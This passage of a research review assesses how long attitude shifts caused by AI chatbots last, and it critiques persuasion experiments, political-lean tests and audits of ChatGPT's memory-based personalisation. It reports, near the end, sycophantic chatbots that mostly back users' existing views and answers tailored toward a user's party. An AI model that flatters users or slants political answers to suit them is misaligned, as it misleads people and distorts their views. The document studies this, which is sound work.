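The coefficient b is the share of a person's immediate change that remained at follow-up. For candidate preference, b was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44), which is the basis for the statement that a third of the effect lasted. It fell to 0.25 when Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original view.

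This method can overstate how long a chatbot's influence lasts. Suppose that 20 people move 10 points during the session and no one else moves. Ten moved because of the chatbot, and they return to their original views within a month. The other ten moved because answering the survey made them reconsider, and they keep their new views. On average, the people who moved kept half of their change, so b is 0.5 even though none of the chatbot's effect remains.

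Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They consider outside influences unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. They also ran simulations, and the method always recovered the true retention. But the chatbot caused every immediate change in the simulated data, so the simulations did not test how the method performs when some of the change has another cause.

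Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem. That comparison put retention at 26%, but the remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. Such comparisons also give erratic results. The effect on people's stated intention to vote for Harris went from 3.06 points to 2.97 at follow-up (97% retained), while the effect on the intention to vote for Trump went from 2.22 to 0.04 (2% retained). Nothing about the two chatbots explains this difference, so it is most likely due to chance.

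The evidence is therefore less secure than *AI chatbots can persuade voters* suggests. That commentary uses the one-third figure to answer critics who think such shifts are short-lived. Still, both estimates are close to the one-month result for GPT-4o and policy attitudes.

### Conspiracy beliefs that stayed lower

The main exception to this pattern is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to persuade them out of the belief, then answered that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

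In the first of Costello and colleagues' two main experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a 0-to-100 scale. Participants rated their belief again after ten days and two months, and neither rating differed significantly from the one right after the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval -2.24 to 2.31). Even if the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had all returned to their original belief, the effect would be 12.7 points, about three quarters of the immediate one.

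These figures predate a correction. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data for 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying abstract still reports a drop of about 20% and an effect that lasted two months.

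The immediate effect has some independent support. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Belief in a conspiracy theory differs from a policy attitude. Someone who thinks the government faked an event may learn a fact that rules it out, and that fact stays true. Support for a tax or a candidate depends on how a person weighs many considerations, and a conversation may only bring some of them to mind for a while. This difference could explain why conspiracy belief stayed lower while policy attitudes moved back toward where they started, but nobody has compared the two in one experiment.

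### Party warmth, expectations and moral judgements

Smaller studies and studies of other outcomes have found very different results. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 1,104 Democrats chat for five minutes with a bot that either spoke as a typical Republican about environmental policy or discussed cats and dogs. The "Republican" bot raised warmth toward Republicans by 9.75 points out of 100. A week later, the difference was 1.03 points (p = 0.16).

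That means 11% of the shift remained, although Lira Luttges and colleagues report about 21%. Their higher figure comes from analyzing participants' ranks instead of their ratings. Ranks are a sensible choice because many participants rated Republicans at or near zero, which makes averages a poor summary. But the researchers had planned to compare means, and only the rank analysis produced a significant result (p = 0.009). They also followed up an earlier experiment, and pooling the two experiments gave a small positive effect after a week (d = 0.12, p = 0.02). Most of the added warmth was gone on all of these measures.

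In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Americans talked to a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. An agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points, compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party. When 1,627 of the 1,983 participants answered again at least four weeks later, this difference was no longer detectable.

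One effect that did last was on how far people thought their party was from their own position. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed with them increased this perceived distance by 5.4 points at first and 3.9 points at follow-up, so about 73% of the effect remained. The chatbots had not changed participants' own positions on the issue, so the study cannot show how long such a change would last.

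*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgements grew after the conversation. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot argued for a more lenient judgement if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. For control scenarios, the chat was neutral. Forty-seven of the participants rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

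The effect was 0.47 points both right after the conversation and at follow-up, once the change in control ratings is subtracted. Ratings in the lenient direction fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at follow-up, while ratings of the control scenarios fell from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38.

The effect in the strict direction rose from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but only 26 people contributed to it. The difference between the immediate and later ratings was not significant in either direction. The study is evidence that the shift lasted two weeks, but it offers little evidence that the shift strengthened. Regression to the mean could also have contributed to the shift, because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, but Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out.

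The table puts the results in order of follow-up time.

| Outcome | Time to follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | 11% using averages, 21% using ranks |
| Moral judgements | 2 weeks | 100% toward leniency, 122% toward strictness |
| Gap in warmth between parties | At least 4 weeks | No detectable effect |
| Policy attitudes | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Candidate preference | More than 1 month | 26% comparing groups, 34% using individual changes |
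| Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | No significant decay |
| Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The shift in how warmly people felt toward political parties had mostly disappeared after a week, while belief in conspiracy theories was still lower after two months. How much of the shift remains seems to depend more on which attitude the researchers measured than on how much time had passed, though the studies also differ in their chatbots, participants and sample sizes.

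### Dropout, later exposure and remembered answers

People who agree to a second survey may be those who enjoyed the conversation or took it seriously. In Hackenburg and colleagues' three attitude experiments, about 69% of the 4,055 participants returned. Return rates were similar whether people had talked to an AI or a human, and AI's advantage held when the researchers adjusted for dropout. This keeps the comparison between AI and humans fair, but those who returned may still differ from those who didn't. If everyone who dropped out had lost the effect entirely, the remaining shift would average about 1.3 points across all participants instead of 1.9.

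People also keep encountering arguments after the session. If both groups see the same news and respond to it alike, the news doesn't affect the difference between them. But a conversation can change what people look for next. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients who had used a medical chatbot around a doctor's visit. Three to six months later, the chatbot still influenced the diagnostic tests they received, although their access had ended after the visit. The researchers suggest that one session may have changed what patients asked for, or that patients had kept consulting other AI tools.

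Both would count as lasting effects of the original session, but an effect that depended on patients continuing to use AI might have faded if they had stopped. A shift caused by search could also depend on what people do afterwards. Someone who reads a slanted answer about nuclear energy may start following different news sources, and those sources could sustain the shift long after the person has forgotten the answer.

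A shift can seem more durable than it is if participants repeat their earlier ratings to look consistent. This should affect short follow-ups most, because people remember their ratings better after ten days than after ten months. The researchers who studied partisan expectations presented their second survey as an unrelated study, which gave people less reason to match their earlier answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That argument is reasonable for the 14% of the effect that remained, but it applies less to the 86% that disappeared, which may have included real persuasion that wore off and polite agreement.

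### When no effect is detectable

A follow-up has to detect a smaller effect than the original experiment did, usually with fewer people. If 14% of an effect remains, detecting it takes about 50 times as many people as detecting the original.

Lin and colleagues simulated 400 scenarios in which some of the effect always survived. A plain comparison of the groups typically found the immediate effect in 83% of the scenarios, but the later effect in only 41%. A researcher who relied on that comparison would often conclude that the shift had vanished when it had only shrunk.

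A lack of significant decay doesn't prove that none of the effect faded. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people took part in a study of conversations meant to make them more aware that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both immediately and two weeks later, and the paper reports 102% retention. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two measurements runs from -0.092 to 0.091, so almost half of the effect could have disappeared.

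### What might make a shift last

Psychologists have long argued that attitudes last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. If so, persuasion by AI should fade quickly, because a chatbot can produce more claims than anyone has time to examine. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI models responded in under a second and averaged 294 words per reply, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words.

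The researchers tested whether this difference explained AI's advantage by making the models write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and matched that of coached debaters (difference 0.0, 95% confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6). The models also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

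The test changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which one mattered, and it measured only the immediate effect. At follow-up, at least as large a share of the effect remained for the AI models as for the human persuaders, which does not fit the prediction that rapid claims have a less lasting effect. But the human estimate is too imprecise to rule the prediction out, because anywhere up to about 26% of the human persuaders' effect could have remained.

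Shifts may also last because people learned something new. That would fit the results for conspiracy beliefs, and the one perception that lasted in the study of partisan expectations was also a belief about where other people stand. The results for party warmth are harder to explain this way. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that their "Republican" bot differed from the control bot mainly by offering facts that contradicted stereotypes, and less by being friendlier, but the warmth still faded within a week.

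What people encounter afterwards could explain that. Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that feelings about the other party have built up over years, and that the media presumably reinforce them every day. They also cite earlier research in which the effects of a single conversation across party lines had disappeared after three months, so conversations between people seem to have the same problem.

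If friends, news and habits pull people back toward their old views, they would work against a shift caused by an opposing system but support one caused by an agreeing system. The shift caused by the agreeing system might therefore fade more slowly, even if it was smaller to begin with.

The closest evidence is Lin and colleagues' result for people who talked to a chatbot that argued for their own candidate. Measured by individual changes, 39% of the shift in likelihood of voting remained among Harris supporters and 44% among Trump supporters, compared with 34% of the shift in candidate preference. These differences are well within the margin of error, and being more likely to vote is not the same as holding a more extreme opinion. Most of the other follow-ups tested chatbots that argued against people's views or for an assigned side, so they provide very little evidence about the effects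 of agreement.

### Would repeated use renew the shift?

People return to search systems far more often than they take part in experiments, so a shift might not need to last long if the next session renews it. Suppose that a system moves someone 10 points in each monthly session, and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. After the second session the total is 10 + 0.4 × 10, or 14 points, and after the third it is 15.6. It levels off at:

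10 / (1 - 0.4) = 16.7 points

Just before each session, the person would still be 6.7 points from where they started. If 14% of each shift were permanent, as in the two-part model, the total would instead keep growing, and twelve sessions would leave a lasting shift of about 17 points.

Both calculations assume that every session is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely. Later answers repeat arguments that the user already knows, and someone near the end of the scale has little room to move. When people searched three times in one sitting for information on Trump and Clinton, the third search added almost nothing to the shift. If the sessions were a month apart, people might forget the arguments in between, which would restore some of the effect, or they might recognise them and lose interest.

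Repeated use could also weaken the effect of a slant, because people ask different questions, use several systems and sometimes get an answer that favours the other side. The effect would build up only if the slant pointed the same way each time, which is more plausible for a system that adapts to the user's views than for one whose sources change from question to question.

Hackenburg et al. and Lira Luttges et al. both leave repeated conversations to future research. Kirk et al.'s month of daily chats and the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots show that longer experiments are practical, but neither involved slanted search. A longer experiment on slanted search would need to survey participants again some weeks after the last session, because ratings taken during the experiment would mix attitude shifts that remained from earlier sessions with the shift from the latest one.

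## Slant in the chatbots people use and its measured effect

Experimenters usually slant their systems deliberately. Sharma and colleagues gave theirs one-sided documents and instructions, and Fisher and colleagues told a model to play a political radical. Commercial chatbots normally have no such instructions, but their answers can still be slanted because of how a company trained the model or what the chatbot has stored about the user. This slant is probably weaker, so it may also shift attitudes less.

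### How far ordinary answers lean

Estimates of a chatbot's political lean depend heavily on how researchers question it. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test by the design studio Convovo. The studio told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races and not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

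A forced choice shows which party a model favors but not how strongly, because even a slight preference, if consistent, would lead the model to name that party's candidate almost every time. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* makes the related criticism that an earlier study's tightly constrained prompts had little to do with how people use chatbots.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found 1,019 political conversations in a collection of real ChatGPT sessions, sent the users' questions to five other models, and had three language models judge all the answers. The table covers the 883 conversations that all three judges rated, with labels decided by majority vote.

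| Model | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 12.8% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% |

Most answers were neutral, and the rest leaned liberal more often than conservative. The percentages are rough because the judges agreed with one another only modestly (average kappa of 0.38). Each judge also rated answers from its own company.

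Human readers also notice a slant. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning.

### ChatGPT with memory on and off

None of these tests used a real person's account, where ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations. Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project tested real accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives the project's preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

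Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each person's own account between October 31 and November 3. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

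Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model was given the four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which ones had used memory. If a model's ratings were biased toward one party, the bias would affect both memory settings about equally and largely cancel out when they are compared. It would still shift the whole scale, so an answer rated 0 is not necessarily neutral.

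The researchers asked every question twice because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time. For example, if two answers without memory typically differ by 0.4 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.5, only the extra 0.1 is due to memory. The audit found an extra difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001), with the largest difference for questions about news.

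Answers also moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations when memory was on (p < 0.05). This figure is an average across Democrats and Republicans, so the shift may have been larger for one group than for the other.

The project concludes that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but its first result shows only that memory changed the slant. In one example, the judges scored the answer given to an Ohio Republican worried about medicine prices at -1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory moved that answer toward the user's party but also made it more balanced. For a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was democracy, the score went from 0 to -3 with memory. Both changes are far larger than the average change of about 0.1 points.

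The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a Nieman Lab note on the audit.

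### Why an audit of answers says little about attitudes

The Princeton researchers measured people's politics before the audit and the slant of the answers afterwards, but not whether anyone's views changed. A second survey would not have isolated the effect of memory, because every participant could read answers from both settings. A link between people's politics and the slant of their answers would not show persuasion either, because ChatGPT may be responding to the politics people already had, for example by giving Democrats more favourable answers about Democrats.

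Nobody knows whether a 0.1-point change in an answer's slant rating changes a reader's attitude rating, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to switch off the chatbot's memory for a random half of users and later compare the two groups' attitudes.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is also studying how chatbots' answers about elections vary by user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

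### Audits with invented users

Other audits have used made-up users, which is cheaper and lets researchers control what the chatbot is told. The simplest method is to state the user's politics. Lazovich, at Northeastern University, told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's affiliation before asking about public figures, and found that left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures. In an MIT study of 16 million election answers, models also responded to statements such as "I am a Democrat", though to varying degrees, according to Fortune (2025).

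Real users seldom state their party, so Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, let ChatGPT infer it from opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. A "Republican" and a "Democratic" user held opposite opinions, and a third, neutral user expressed none. ChatGPT received the opinions either through custom instructions (a settings box where users describe themselves) or through its memory of earlier chats. The researchers then asked GPT-4o eight questions in new chats, including how to improve America and how climate change affects the world.

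Some answers differed a great deal. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders to the Republican with custom instructions, and climate action and education for girls to the Democrat. Its answers about the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone, and the researchers found no link between the user's politics and the news stories it selected.

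They also measured the overlap in wording with Jaccard similarity, the share of all the different words in two answers that appear in both. It averaged 0.24 or 0.25 for every pairing of the Republican's answers with the Democrat's. The Democrat's answers with memory and with custom instructions were more alike than that (0.30), as expected if the answers were politically tailored. The Republican's were not (0.23), so this measure gives only mixed evidence of tailoring.

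The neutral user's answers overlapped most with those for the Democrat who used custom instructions (0.32). Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take this as a sign that ChatGPT leans left by default. Layout may explain part of the overlap. For at least one question, the neutral and Democratic answers shared headings such as "Why it Matters", while the Republican answer was in plain paragraphs.

The Princeton design avoids the main weakness of this study, in which the researchers asked most questions only once per version. Without repeats, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between two answers was due to chance. The invented users were also unusually political, with stored profiles that held little except opinions on divisive issues, whereas a real account may mostly contain work, recipes and travel plans. The Republican profile was also difficult to create. When 20 messages against diversity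 programmes produced no stored memory, the researchers told ChatGPT directly to remember the opinion. ChatGPT stored the Democrat's support for such programmes after one message.

Audits with invented users are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT can tailor its answers to a user's politics. The Princeton audit, which found a small amount of tailoring, is better evidence of how much ChatGPT does this in practice.

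### History summaries that shifted opinions

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's ordinary lean, or one it is instructed to adopt, affects readers. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the default version as "a historian and teacher" and received politicised instructions for the liberal and conservative versions. All versions were factually accurate.

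Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 (p < 0.05) | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | -0.11 (p < 0.05) | -0.13 |

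The default summary moved opinions by the equivalent of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about half as far as the deliberately liberal summary did. The conservative summary had a significant effect only among conservatives, while the liberal one affected liberals, moderates and conservatives.

The evidence for the default effect is weaker than it looks from the average, because the effect was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The groups may have been too small to show it. If they were all equal in size, about 160 people of each ideology read each version, and a comparison that small would miss a true effect of 0.14 about three times in four. However, Shu and colleagues also report moderate statistical support for no effect in each ideological group. If there were no effect in any of the three, there could hardly be one overall.

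The comparison with Wikipedia shows only that GPT-4o's text left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, not that it was slanted in any absolute sense. The choice of events also mattered. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, says that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because many people already hold firm opinions about them.

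### Conversations with and without instructions to persuade

Aldahoul and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of chatbots' ordinary slant with slant added by instruction. In a preregistered experiment, 1,523 Americans considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a three-minute chat or no chat. Some chatted with a model whose earlier survey answers on that topic had been relatively liberal or relatively conservative, and others with a third model instructed to present both sides. The researchers told the liberal and conservative models either to argue for their side or only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants then chose to support or oppose the proposal.

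Without instructions to persuade, the models had no detectable effect. The estimated shift toward the model's side was -0.2 percentage points (p = 0.83), and the top of the confidence interval was about 1.4 points. Instructions to argue for a side added 10.6 points (p < 0.0001). The average shift of 3.5 points that Aldahoul and colleagues report across all the conversations came from the models with persuasive instructions.

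This is strong evidence that a model's answers to a political questionnaire do not predict whether it will persuade people, but weaker evidence that people resist a mild slant. The researchers selected models by how they answered survey questions while playing a voter, and a model that picks "support" in a survey may still give a balanced account in a chat. The main analysis also included 391 chats in which the participant sent no message.

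Familiarity could again explain why the default history summaries shifted opinions while the natural conversations did not, since people know much more about guns and taxes than about the Seattle strike. The formats also differed. Everyone in the history study read a prepared text, whereas chat users could ask about whatever they liked.

### Chatbots compared with internet search

A chatbot's effect depends partly on what it replaces, since people might otherwise look for the same information elsewhere. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with internet search in the United Kingdom. The researchers assigned 584 people to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 to internet search. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice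 and COVID-19. The other two served as a control for changes unrelated to the research.

Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements from 1 to 7 before and after using a chatbot or search. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points with chatbots and 0.08 with search, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points with chatbots and 0.10 with search. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

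The researchers conclude that chatbots and search improved knowledge to the same extent. In their statistical model, doing the research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search changed this by 0.02 (95% interval -0.09 to 0.13). They had decided in advance to treat differences between -0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Showing equivalence would require the whole interval to lie within that range, but it extends past both ends. The trial found no difference, but it could have missed one as large as half the effect of doing the research.

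Participants' political views moved in a progressive direction after they did research, by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. Without the search group, researchers might have attributed the shift to the chatbots' slant. Luettgau and colleagues also found no difference in "extremism", but they defined it as crossing from one side of the scale to the other, so the result does not show whether people became more entrenched in views they already held.

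In a separate trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o changed beliefs no more with sycophantic or persuasive instructions than without them. The analysis may have hidden a shift, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the persuasion experiments. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user already believed, and the persuasive version supported a randomly chosen side. The statistical model did not account for which side the chatbot took, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Scoring each person's shift toward the chatbot's side would have avoided this.

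The comparison is also becoming dated because many people now use products that combine chatbots with web search. The chatbots in the comparison had no live web access, and the search engines had no AI summaries.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Experiments can overstate what happens in ordinary use because they tend to make the slant stronger. Persuasive instructions added 10.6 points, which shows how much this can matter. Even the search summaries that Xu and colleagues tested, which look much like Google's, mentioned only benefits or only harms.

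Experiments also make people discuss topics they might never have asked a chatbot about. Luettgau and colleagues estimate from a survey of 2,499 people that at most 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. If a chatbot moved each of those users by 5 points, the average shift across the electorate would be at most 0.65 points. This calculation assumes that those users respond like participants in an experiment. Voters who seek advice may be less decided and easier to persuade, or they may be looking for reasons to support a choice they have already made.

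The number of people exposed is harder to estimate in the United States. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. It also cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Those summaries reach many people who never chose to consult a chatbot about politics.

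Single-session studies may also understate the effect on people who use chatbots every day, if part of each shift lasts until the next session. Karell told Dolan that small effects might accumulate over many uses, but nobody has tested this with chatbots' ordinary answers about history.

Users also choose their own questions and often word them to suit what they already think. Ordinary chatbots may add to this imbalance, because the standard model that gave users more supporting than opposing arguments was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. People can also choose a chatbot whose politics they like, whereas experimenters assign one at random.

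A chatbot's memory of its user could strengthen or weaken its usual lean. If ChatGPT's answers lean slightly left by default, personalisation pushes the answers a Democrat gets further left, and the effects could add up over months. For a Republican, it pulls the answers back toward the middle.
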